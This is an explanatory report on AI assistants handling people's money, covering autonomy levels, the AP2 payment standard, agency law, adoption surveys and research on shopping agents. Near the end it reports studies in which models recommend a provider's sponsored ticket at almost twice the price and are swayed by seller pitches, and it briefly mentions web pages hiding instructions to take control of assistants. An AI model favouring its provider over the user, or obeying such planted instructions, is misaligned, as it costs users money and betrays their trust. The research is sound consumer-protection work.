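# Delegating personal affairs to AI assistants, and who is responsible when they mismanage money

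## What does it mean to delegate your affairs to an AI assistant?

Delegating personal affairs to an AI assistant means letting software act in a person's name, using that person's accounts and money. A chatbot can list flights to Lisbon, but an assistant can also choose one, enter the passenger's details and pay. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four UK regulators, similarly distinguishes ordinary generative AI, which responds to queries, from agentic AI, which plans a course of action and carries it out. The user is the person whose affairs the assistant handles, and the provider is the company that offers the assistant.

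The affairs in question are mostly routine. *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the examples of ordering groceries, rescheduling doctor's appointments and managing personal finances. Even these tasks can require access to the user's login credentials, financial and health records and past messages, and sometimes live control of their computer. More access makes an assistant more useful but also lets it do more damage.

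People have let machines pay their bills for decades. A direct debit pays the electricity company every month, but it follows a fixed rule, and the customer knows in advance who will receive the money and for what. *Agentic AI and consumers*, from the UK's competition regulator (Competition and Markets Authority, 2026), describes the newer systems as making context-dependent judgements about when to act, when to ask for confirmation, and how to trade one aim off against another. It calls the change a move "from using tools to delegating outcomes". An assistant told "Stop me overpaying for insurance" has to work out what that outcome requires, while one told "Pay this bill on the first of the month" only has to follow a rule.

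In March 2026 the regulator found that the shopping assistants consumers encountered were still narrow and usually asked the user to confirm. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, said that the four UK regulators were preparing for wider use of personal AI agents. On 16 November, DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that bring these products to market.

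### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do unaided. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a better-known descendant. For AI assistants, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, adopted the same five roles and gave an everyday example of each.

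Four degrees are enough for questions about lost money. The collaborator and consultant roles can merge because, in Mills's account, the person still takes part in the decision in both.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What the user decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Explains or summarises on request | Everything | Summarises the terms of a savings account |
| Recommends | Compares options and proposes one | Whether to follow the advice | Compares accounts and draws up a plan for switching |
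| Acts after approval | Prepares each step and waits | Yes or no, step by step | Fills in a transfer for the user to sign off |
| Acts under a standing mandate | Acts repeatedly within limits, without asking | The limits, beforehand | Moves savings whenever a better rate appears, and logs each move |

When an assistant only informs or recommends, even terrible advice causes a loss only if the user decides to follow it. Requiring the user's approval before the assistant acts is sometimes a lighter form of the same safeguard, but Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", where users stop reading what they approve. They also point out that an assistant that needs only a simple click before doing something risky is almost as risky as one that needs no click. Someone who approves forty transfers in a row without reading them has effectively given the assistant a standing mandate.

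Under a standing mandate, the user gives consent before the transactions take place. Mills expects consent to become "more continuous and conditional", with consumers setting boundaries in advance. For example, AP2's *Payment Mandate*, part of a technical standard for payments by AI assistants, lets a user set a range for each amount, a total budget, a window of dates and a list of permitted payees. A sample entry in the AP2 documentation allows an assistant to reuse one permission monthly, up to 12 times. A computer can check all of these limits, but an instruction such as "nothing I'd regret" is harder to check.

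Feng and colleagues call the user an "observer" at their highest level of AI autonomy. An observer can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch, but cannot steer the assistant. Most standing mandates over money give the user more control, since the user at least chooses the limits.

Feng and colleagues stress that how far an assistant acts alone is a design choice, separate from how capable it is. A developer can make a very capable assistant ask before every action or let a mediocre one run unattended. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things a system can act on. An assistant that monitors a bank balance all day but cannot make payments is highly autonomous, yet it can lose very little money directly. The settings may also vary by task, so a user might let an assistant buy groceries without approval but not make pension decisions alone.

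An "operator" is a person on Feng and colleagues' scale but a piece of software on the DRCF's. Feng and colleagues' labels describe the human, while the DRCF's five levels, which the law firm Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor, describe the machine.

### Who takes part in one delegated payment

*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user telling an assistant to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard that Google announced in September 2025 and has since donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. Many assistants pay in other ways, but AP2 is useful here because it specifies who does what.

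The assistant first restates what it understands the user to want. The user confirms this on a trusted screen, for instance with a fingerprint, and so signs what AP2 calls an open mandate, a set of conditions not yet tied to a particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires that screen to run on ordinary deterministic code with no language model, because the standard treats the assistant as a potential attacker. The user can then leave. When the price falls, the assistant fills a basket, the merchant returns a signed checkout, and the assistant uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for that exact basket. The wallet or other holder of the card details checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

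AP2 calls this "human not present". In the "human present" version, the user sees and approves the finished basket, which corresponds to acting after approval in the table above.

Five parties matter for the question of who bears a loss.

- The user controls the instruction, the limits and the decision to delegate in the first place.
- The provider controls the product: which actions the assistant can take, when it must stop and ask, and what records it keeps. AP2's *Core Concepts* names Gemini and ChatGPT as examples of the service the user talks to. The provider can also add a system prompt, a set of background instructions that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that such instructions generally take priority over the user's own.
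- The model maker trains the underlying AI model, and so shapes how well it follows instructions and how it fills the gaps in them. Sometimes the model maker and the provider are the same company. AP2 has no separate role for the model maker.
- The platform is the bank, card issuer, broker or wallet through which the money moves. It can refuse a transaction, cap it or demand further proof of identity.
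- The merchant controls the price, the stock and the refund terms. Under AP2 a merchant who finds the request too vague can also insist that the user come back and confirm.

A single company may fill several of these roles, and under AP2 it takes on the duties of each. A large technology firm, for example, could supply the model, the assistant and the wallet.

The checks in this chain compare a purchase with the limits the user stated. If the user named a size and a price and the shoes match both, every check passes, even if the shoes are ugly or badly made. The AP2 documentation lists the user, the developer, the merchant and the payment network among those who might be accountable for an erroneous payment. The standard does not specify who is accountable, but it provides signed records that others can use as evidence in a dispute.

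The law firm Goodwin explains in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* that this argument can arise in two separate disputes. The user may disagree with the bank about whether the payment should stand, or with the provider about whether the assistant did what the user asked. The outcome of one dispute does not settle the other.

### Principal, agent and authority

The legal terms for acting on someone else's behalf predate software that can do so. Suppose a firm gives Tom, an office assistant, a company card and tells him to send a contract overnight for no more than $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. (the errand comes from Riedl and Desai). The firm is the principal, and Tom, who acts on its behalf, is its agent. His authority is his power to bind the firm. The firm's instructions give him actual authority, which includes implied authority to do whatever he reasonably understands the errand to need. The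 firm didn't name a courier, so Tom may pay $95 for a private one instead of $75 for the post if he has good reason to doubt the post. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and owes the firm the extra $50. But the courier saw only that Tom had a company card. If a principal's own conduct leads outsiders to believe that an agent has authority, the agent has apparent authority, and the outsider can hold the principal to the deal even if the agent broke private instructions.

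Computer scientists also use the word "agent", but for any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Tom agreed to work for the firm, owes it loyalty and care, and can repay $50 from his wages, whereas software has agreed to nothing and owns nothing. Riedl and Desai therefore warn against treating the two kinds of agent as equivalent, though they find that law and computer science both struggle with the fact that no instruction covers everything. Lawyers fill the gap by asking what a reasonable agent would have understood, and AI developers try to fill it by training models to infer what people want.

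### Three senses of "responsible"

Now suppose a colleague carelessly writes down the wrong address, Tom copies it exactly onto the label, and the contract goes to the wrong town. Tom, the colleague and the firm are all "responsible" in ordinary English, but in different senses. Tom's label caused the misdelivery, the colleague deserves the blame, and the firm pays for a second courier.

Being responsible for an outcome can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, or having to pay for it. Often all three apply to the same person, but they don't have to. An insurer pays for storm damage that it neither caused nor could have prevented, and a careless driver who hits nothing deserves blame but has no damage to pay for.

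The three senses of responsibility diverge more often with AI assistants. "The AI was responsible" may be true as a statement about causes and still leave open who pays for the loss. Blame is harder to assign. The user may have given a sloppy instruction, the provider may have left out a confirmation step, the model maker may have trained a model that guesses when it should check with the user, and quite possibly nobody did anything most people would call careless. Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace as models change over time and firms rely more on outside model providers.

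People usually want anyone who handles their money to be "answerable", which means that the person must explain what happened and make good the loss if they did the work badly. Tom is answerable to his firm, but his label printer isn't, even when it causes the problem.

### Maya's three cases

Maya and her three cases are invented. In each case, she gave the assistant access herself, and no thief or hacker is involved.

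In Case A, Maya is abroad and tells her assistant to book her a ticket home on a certain day for less than $1,000. She lets it pay with her stored card without showing her the itinerary first. It buys a non-refundable $900 ticket for the right date and destination. But the ticket has a one-hour connection at an airport where she has to clear customs and recheck her bag, and she cannot make it. Maya never mentioned connections. Goodwin uses a very similar flight to show that disputes are likely to arise over details that neither the user nor the provider addressed.

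In Case B, Maya has $20,000 in an investment account with an online broker. She gives the assistant permission to trade and tells it to "keep it safe". She approves none of the trades. When she next looks, the account holds $14,000, a loss of $6,000, or 30%. She had not specified what types of investment to use, the largest loss she would accept, or when she would need the money.

Case C involves an insurance add-on. Maya gives the assistant a standing mandate to look after her household bills, with a monthly spending limit. At renewal, her insurer offers extra cover for $40 a month. The assistant accepts without asking her because the charge is within her limit. She notices it after 30 months, having paid $1,200 for cover she did not know she had.

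## How much do people already delegate?

Few people yet let an assistant buy, trade and renew without asking them, as Maya does. In surveys from 2026, between a fifth and a quarter of Americans use AI for their finances, and more than a quarter regularly ask it about their health, but nearly all of this is advice they can ignore. The best count of people who have opened an account for an assistant to trade in comes from the US broker Robinhood, where about half a percent of customers have done so.

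### Money

Three-quarters of Americans have never used AI for their finances, according to Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026). The polling company ran the survey for itself in March 2026, and asked 1,000 US adults how they had used AI for "managing your finances and/or investing". Respondents could choose several answers. Some had used AI for research, with 14% looking into financial topics and 11% into investment options. 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment on that basis.

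Even these 5%, about 50 people, belong under "recommends" on the four-degree scale, because they got an idea from AI and then decided to invest. None of the available answers describes an assistant that places trades itself, as Maya's does in Case B. Anyone in her position would have had to pick the closest answer or "other", which fewer than 2% chose.

*Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), an April press release from the consulting and accounting firm EY, reports that 49% of 18,152 people surveyed in 23 countries had used AI to support savings and investment decisions in the previous six months. That is almost twice Verasight's 25%. Beyond advice, 14% had allowed AI to select financial providers on their behalf, and 11% had "deferred to AI" to manage their finances with little or no human intervention, which would be a standing mandate if taken literally.

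The gap may arise because the two surveys cover different people. EY weighted each country equally, so Americans make up only about 4% of its total. If 25% of EY's American respondents had used AI in this way, as in Verasight's survey, the other 22 countries would need to average only 50% for the total to reach 49%. The two surveys may therefore agree about the United States, but EY's release gives no separate American figure to confirm this. EY also cautions that its results for India, mainland China, Brazil and Japan represent only people with internet access, which probably raises the total.

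Wording may matter too. Verasight set no time limit and EY counted only the past six months, which on its own should make EY's figure lower. But "support savings and investment decisions" is loose enough to cover a spending forecast in a banking app, or asking a chatbot what a pension is. EY's release also compares the 50% of graduates who "view" AI as very or extremely helpful for detecting fraud with the 28% of people with a high-school education who "use" it for that. Those are different questions, and treating them as one makes the release weak evidence for a figure as striking as the 11%.

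Sponsors can also have an interest in the results. EY advises banks, insurers and asset managers, and in its release it tells them that they have an opportunity to "capture new market share". A high figure helps to sell that advice. A low figure can also serve a sponsor's interest. Addition Wealth, a financial guidance company, surveyed 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 in April 2026. PLANADVISER's *While Clients May Be Using AI, They Still Want Human Support* reports that 72% wanted a human leading or actively involved in their financial guidance, while 5% preferred guidance that came entirely from AI. Addition Wealth's chief executive concluded that people turn to a human adviser for bigger decisions.

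Yet Addition Wealth's figure for people who use AI for their finances, 21%, is close to Verasight's. The two American surveys had different sponsors and different questions but produced similar results, so between a fifth and a quarter is a reasonable estimate for the United States. A country-by-country breakdown would be needed to tell how much of EY's higher figure comes from other countries and how much from loose wording.

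### Robinhood's agentic accounts

The accounts people have opened are a useful check on what they tell pollsters. Since late May 2026, Robinhood has let customers connect an AI assistant to a dedicated brokerage account, where the assistant can trade with whatever money the customer moves in.

Published counts of these accounts seem to conflict. The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that customers had opened more than 70,000 by early that month, out of 27.7 million customers overall. In August, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) gave a lower figure of "at least 50,000", out of some 14 million active users, and dated the launch to July.

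Robinhood dates the launch to May, so the 50,000 is probably an earlier count from the same period of growth. It is also a minimum, so 70,000 is consistent with it. The percentages also use different bases. The 50,000 is 0.36% of 14 million active users, while the 70,000 is 0.25% of 27.7 million customers, so the smaller count looks like the larger share.

Both are now out of date. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, or about 0.5% of the customer base reported in July. A month later, chief executive Vlad Tenev put the money involved at more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language transcript of the company's call with investors. Robinhood's customers hold nearly $400 billion on the platform, so assistants had access to roughly one dollar in every 1,600.

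That works out at about $1,700 per account, or less if the number of accounts kept growing in October. Maya, with $20,000 under her assistant's control, would be far above the average. Tenev stressed that the accounts start empty, so customers chose to move in every dollar. He also told investors that adoption was speeding up.

Robinhood's customers have been more willing to use its automated investing service, a more conventional kind of delegation that the company added in 2025. The service manages a customer's portfolio for a small percentage fee. By late April 2026 it had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets, according to The Information, or about $5,600 per customer.

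An assistant with access to an agentic account may not be trading. Robinhood counts almost 30 million uses of its tools by assistants each day, about 200 per account, but that includes looking up share prices. A Robinhood executive told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research, while others were comparing an assistant's results with their own or pitting several assistants against each other. The head of ThinkMarkets, another broker that lets assistants connect, told Adoni that most people used its product for analysis and research, though trading volume was rising.

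The 150,000 accounts could therefore fall under any of the four degrees. In September, Robinhood announced a version with the assistant built into its own app, where the customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. The company also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an assistant carries out around the clock, but described them as "coming soon". Robinhood's published counts don't show how many customers have switched approval off, which is the figure that would matter most here.

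### Purchases

In shopping, too, many people consult AI but few trust it to pay. PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, gives the share who consult AI in the title of *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026). In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reported in November that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

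That 23% is well below the figure from a survey by Croud, a marketing agency. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reported in August that the survey found 69% of Americans open to AI purchasing on their behalf. Both figures can be right, because people can be open to something without committing to a date, while a question about trust concerns the technology as it is now. Croud also has clients who would welcome evidence that shoppers are about to change their habits. Its survey found that 39% of AI users check a recommendation against four or more sources before they buy, and people who check that carefully don't seem ready to let an assistant pay unsupervised.

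Retailers' own figures are lower still. Wahba cites a November 2026 analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. The chief executives of Target and Kohl's described sales through assistants as small. The research firm Emarketer found that visits to US retail sites from AI rose 393% in a year, though from a low base.

One figure looks much bigger. Amazon's shopping assistant "supported" $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business, according to the consultancy Kearney. But an assistant can support a sale just by informing or recommending, such as by answering a question about the product, while the shopper still places the order.

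Web traffic is an imperfect measure of delegated buying. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) describes a shopper who asks an assistant to compare products, discovers a new retailer, and then buys somewhere else. The retailer sees the visit but cannot connect it to the sale. If an assistant instead buys through a checkout inside a chat window, the retailer may record a sale without an ordinary visit to its website. These figures are too early to reflect the wallet OpenAI launched in November 2026, which lets assistants pay within a customer's limits.

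### Health

Many people ask AI about their health. In March 2026, KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that about as many adults were turning to AI for health information as to social media. Its June report (KFF, 2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, compared with 31% for social media. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and got a broadly similar result. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of adults or fewer used chatbots for medical advice. Pew's question was narrower, because someone can look up a condition without asking for advice about it.

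People use chatbots both before and after they see a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), also from Pew, describes people using them to make their own diagnoses and to try to understand their lab results. Nearly all of them found the information helpful, though they may not have known whether it was correct.

KFF found in March that the cost of care and difficulty getting it drove many people, especially younger ones, to AI. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found the biggest increases in use among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users. It also found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who may have no doctor to catch a mistake.

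Almost all of this belongs under "informs". The percentages cover people seeking information, and they give little idea of how many let an assistant book appointments, reorder prescriptions or argue with an insurer about a bill. They also don't separate people who paste in a lab result for one question from people who connect their health records, which gives the assistant continuing access even if it never acts on them.

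### Scheduling, email and the household

PYMNTS's *The New AI Handshake* (2026) has the most detailed figures on everyday chores, covering 2,111 US adults and 54 personal activities in March 2026. Among people who had used AI for at least one of those activities, 30% had used it to draft texts or emails and 27% to plan meals or grocery lists. The shares among all adults are lower.

A drafted email is close to "acts after approval", since the user still has to send it. A grocery list is only a recommendation until somebody orders the food. "Managing household logistics" was one of the fastest-growing activities, up 2.8 percentage points since the previous autumn, but it could mean anything from writing a chore rota to rescheduling deliveries.

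PYMNTS points out that many of the growing uses of AI are closely related to spending decisions. For example, the use of AI to find discount codes rose by 2.9 points, and an assistant that already finds the code and fills the shopping list needs to do little more to place the order. But the share of people using AI to find hotels, restaurants and attractions fell by 1.7 points.

Some households have already given a device a standing mandate, although they probably wouldn't call it that. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly one in ten US adults said they had a smart thermostat with AI features. A thermostat that learns when the house is empty and adjusts the heating makes small decisions about the owner's money all winter, without the owner approving each one. The amounts are modest, and the owner can check the setting. About a third of adults had a smart speaker, but people mostly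 use these to play music and get answers to questions.

### Where people want to keep the decision

People become much less comfortable when AI acts alone. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, surveyed 4,073 adults in September and October 2025 and asked about AI agents that could make decisions and act without approval for each step. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* gives the share who were at least somewhat comfortable with each example:

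- 32% with an agent moving money between accounts to avoid fees
- 31% with an agent switching their insurance plan
- 15% with an agent deciding to apply for credit in their name

By comparison, 75% were comfortable with AI recommending a driving route. Perhaps the most surprising result is that two-thirds weren't comfortable with the money transfer, even though the money stays with its owner and a mistaken transfer is usually easy to undo. Consumer Reports campaigns for stronger rules on AI, which these results support. The survey also predates Robinhood's agentic accounts, so most respondents were judging products they had never tried.

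Consumer Reports also asked what people would want if an AI system made an error that affected them, and 48% wanted a human to review the decision, 47% wanted a clear explanation of what went wrong, and 40% wanted compensation for any harm.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans, hiring, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and around half thought AI should play no part in such decisions. This is good evidence that people distrust unsupervised AI, but much weaker evidence about delegating their own affairs, because these are decisions that institutions make about people. Someone might refuse to let a bank's AI reject their loan application and still be happy for their own assistant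 to shop around for the loan.

The reasons people give suggest that better assistants alone won't persuade everyone. PYMNTS found that 41% of consumers preferred to start AI themselves, while 36% wanted it to offer information unprompted and the rest had no preference. Among those who preferred to start it themselves, 74% wanted to control when AI was involved, 56% didn't want it monitoring them, and only 20% doubted that it would get things right. However, 55% of the heaviest users preferred AI to offer information unprompted, compared with 18% of light users. Using AI more may make people more comfortable with this, or people who are already comfortable may use AI more.

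Discomfort is also a poor predictor of what people will do. Half of the Rutgers respondents said they were worried about AI, and so did 48% of those who used it every day.

Even estimates of general AI use depend heavily on who answers, and can differ by more than 20 points. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, and Addition Wealth found that 74% used AI in their everyday lives, but Gottfried and colleagues found that only about half used chatbots. Rutgers surveyed an opt-in online panel and asked whether people had ever used a tool. Addition Wealth excluded everyone over 64, and Pew found that roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot.

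### What the figures miss

The table gives the most useful figure for each kind of task at each degree of delegation. The percentages have different bases, so they can't be added or ranked.

| Degree | Money | Purchases | Health | Scheduling and household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | 14% of US adults have researched financial topics (Verasight) | 48% of online shoppers use AI before buying (PYMNTS) | 29% of US adults ask at least monthly (KFF) | No clear figure |
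| Recommends | 5% of US adults have made an investment based on AI (Verasight) | 30% of people who use AI for personal tasks have had it find product links (PYMNTS) | A quarter of US adults or fewer use chatbots for medical advice (Gottfried and colleagues) | 27% of people who use AI for personal tasks have planned meals or groceries (PYMNTS) |
| Acts after approval | An unknown share of 150,000 accounts (Robinhood) | No clear figure | No clear figure | 30% of people who use AI for personal tasks have drafted messages (PYMNTS) |
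| Acts under a standing mandate | An unknown share of the same accounts, and a doubtful 11% (EY) | No clear figure | No clear figure | About 10% of US adults have an AI thermostat (Gottfried and colleagues) |

The figures get less reliable towards the bottom of the table. EY's 11% is the only percentage meant to measure standing mandates over money, and it may include people who were thinking of an automated investment service or a savings app that rounds up their purchases. Both can run for years without human intervention, but neither has to interpret an instruction like "keep it safe".

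Surveys are also badly suited to finding standing mandates, because they rely on people remembering them, and people are less likely to report a permission the longer it goes unnoticed. If a pollster had called Maya in the twentieth month of Case C and asked whether AI had chosen any financial products for her in the past six months, she would have said no. The assistant had accepted the insurance add-on more than a year earlier, and she didn't know about it.

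The platforms could publish better figures, since they keep the records. A broker knows which customers have turned off approval for each trade. A wallet that uses the AP2 payment standard can read the spending limit and expiry date on a user's permission. From records like these, platforms could publish how many permissions are active, how old they are, how much money they cover and how long ago each user last checked them.

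Robinhood's figures cover accounts, assets and tool use, but not whether the customers who handed over that $250 million have made or lost money.

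## How do assistants mismanage money?

An assistant can lose a user's money by misunderstanding its task, guessing wrongly when instructions are incomplete, being swayed by how a seller presents an offer, favouring its provider, or correctly carrying out a poor decision. Researchers have produced most of these failures in simulated shops, and a few have happened with real money. How often they happen to ordinary users is still unknown.

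### Lobstar Wilde and the $450,000 gift

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 but sent roughly $450,000. Its owner, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

Pash had given the bot a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000, an X account and the ability to trade. He told it to be itself and have fun, and he mentions no spending limit. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency in the bot's name, and the token's creator gave the bot 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people on X begged the bot for money, it would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and send it to them.

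Then an overly long name in the bot's records crashed its session, and Pash had to start a new one. The bot's saved notes survived, but its knowledge of the 52 million tokens had existed only in the lost conversation. Pash told it to catch up by reading its old messages. From these it picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but it didn't learn that it already owned a large number of them.

Next, someone on X asked for 4 solana (a cryptocurrency), then worth about $320, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The bot bought about $300 of its own token. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent everything.

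ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported a different theory from a user on X, that the bot meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a raw figure as 52.439 million. Under either explanation, the bot could have caught the mistake by comparing the transfer's value with the $300 it meant to give.

The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to the bot misreading a request. Pash says the bot interpreted the request correctly but misread its own wallet. His account is probably more accurate, because he had the bot's records and the OECD summary is AI-generated.

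Pash had a reason to want a good story, though. The token's price jumped 32% afterwards, according to a CoinDesk article that the crypto exchange MEXC republished, and some people on X suspected a publicity stunt. By the end of the day, the bot's wallet held more than $300,000.

The lost tokens were a gift from strangers and hadn't come out of Pash's $50,000, though in practice they belonged to him. The $450,000 was also only their value on paper. The recipient sold them for about $40,000, probably because selling so many at once pushed the price down.

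Pash, a professional who knew how the bot's memory worked, still missed the problem. Most users would not have known that restarting a session could clear an assistant's memory of what was in their account.

### Filling in what the user left out

In Case A, Maya had not mentioned connections, so the assistant had to judge how much a comfortable one was worth, and it judged poorly.

Someone who asks an assistant to buy toothpaste rarely says how much extra they would pay for a slightly better rating. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how AI models make that trade-off when the instructions don't specify it. The researchers built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose products from nearly 4,000 versions of its pages. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, and badges such as "Sponsored" and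 "Overall Pick". Because these changes were random, their effects on the models' choices could be separated from the effects of product quality.

The researchers then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score and higher-scoring products are chosen more often. They used the scores to calculate how far a seller could raise the price before the increase cancelled out an advantage. For example, under Claude Sonnet 4 the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.060 to the score, and each one-unit increase in the logarithm of price subtracts 1.623. The badge therefore offsets a price increase of about 92%, since e^(1.060/1.623) is about 1.92.

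| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| First row instead of second | roughly 100% | roughly 100% | 17% |

Suppose two similar rucksacks are rated 4.5 and 4.6, and the first costs $20. GPT-4.1 would be equally likely to choose either if the second cost about $33, and Gemini 2.5 Flash if it cost about $25. Some shoppers would gladly pay $33 for the higher rating and others would find that far too much, but a user who typed "buy me a rucksack" didn't choose either model's trade-off between price and rating.

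Users can close some of these gaps themselves. When the researchers told the models to prioritise price, the models became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge. But this only works for gaps the user notices. Maya could have asked for a two-hour connection if she had thought of it.

Another approach is to make the assistant stop when it doesn't have enough information. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests when a shopping assistant should buy without asking. The assistant is told that the user wants the purchase completed and doesn't want to hear from it unless truly necessary. A second, cheaper AI model is given the user's stated concern and the product information, but not the instruction to go ahead. If the second model judges that the information doesn't justify a purchase, the assistant has to ask the user to confirm.

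The separation makes sense because a user's wish to be left alone is not evidence that a product is suitable. A user may sincerely want no interruptions and still be annoyed to receive a rucksack that doesn't fit their laptop.

### Steered by the seller

An assistant that reads sellers' listings can be swayed by how they are presented. In a mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Telling the models tested to ignore position made little difference. Position also affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

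The "Overall Pick" badge also had a large effect. For a product that the models would otherwise choose 10% of the time, it raised the rate to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" badge lowered the rate to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

The shop controls badges and product positions, but sellers write their own descriptions. The researchers had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the assistant, without inventing features. In three-quarters of the cases, this had no statistically significant effect. In the rest, the effect was sometimes large. One brand of toilet paper gained 15.4 percentage points of market share when the assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.

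Assistants aren't necessarily making a mistake when they favour products with badges or those at the top of the page. An "Overall Pick" badge may be a sign of quality, and human shoppers have the same preferences. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) provides better evidence of steering because it looks for the price at which a sales pitch stops working.

Researchers matched pairs of headphones and pairs of coffee machines on price, rating and specifications, then added one sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one product in each pair. They raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the AI model picks that product no more than half the time. They also swapped the order of the products and which one carried the sentence, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't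 distort the average.

At equal prices, six of the sales pitches won at least 95% of the time, so they looked equally powerful. But their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which means that on $100 headphones they were worth between $1.60 and $21.40 to the seller.

One of the largest premiums went to a product whose listing said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, compared with an otherwise identical one whose listing said that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it. The two statements give the same information, so a user who saw them side by side would have no reason to pay more for the first product. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found strong biases in AI shoppers, even though software doesn't have the mental limits that psychologists use to explain such biases in people.

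Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In a later poster on the mock-shop study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues found the same broad pattern in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A product's position still affected the models' choices, in ways that differed by model, and the models were less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. But the models have improved at simple tasks where one product is clearly the best.

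Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found more encouraging results when they compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The AI shoppers searched more widely than people did, and a product's position affected their final choice mainly when they used less reasoning effort. This suggests a provider could reduce the effect of position by letting the assistant reason for longer, although that costs more to run.

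More capable models aren't always harder to manipulate. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment called DECEPTICON in which larger models were more susceptible to manipulative page designs, including subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. Some web pages go further and hide instructions intended to take control of the assistant, which is also a security problem.

Maya's insurer in Case C did nothing so elaborate. A price below her monthly limit was enough.

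### Serving the provider

Even if no seller tricks it, an assistant may favour whoever pays its provider. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an imaginary travel company that earned a commission on certain airlines. In its background instructions, the company suggested that the AI model prioritise those airlines, but did not require it to. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored ticket or an equivalent one at almost half the price.

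Eighteen of 23 models recommended the expensive ticket more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random so that the models' brand preferences wouldn't affect the result.

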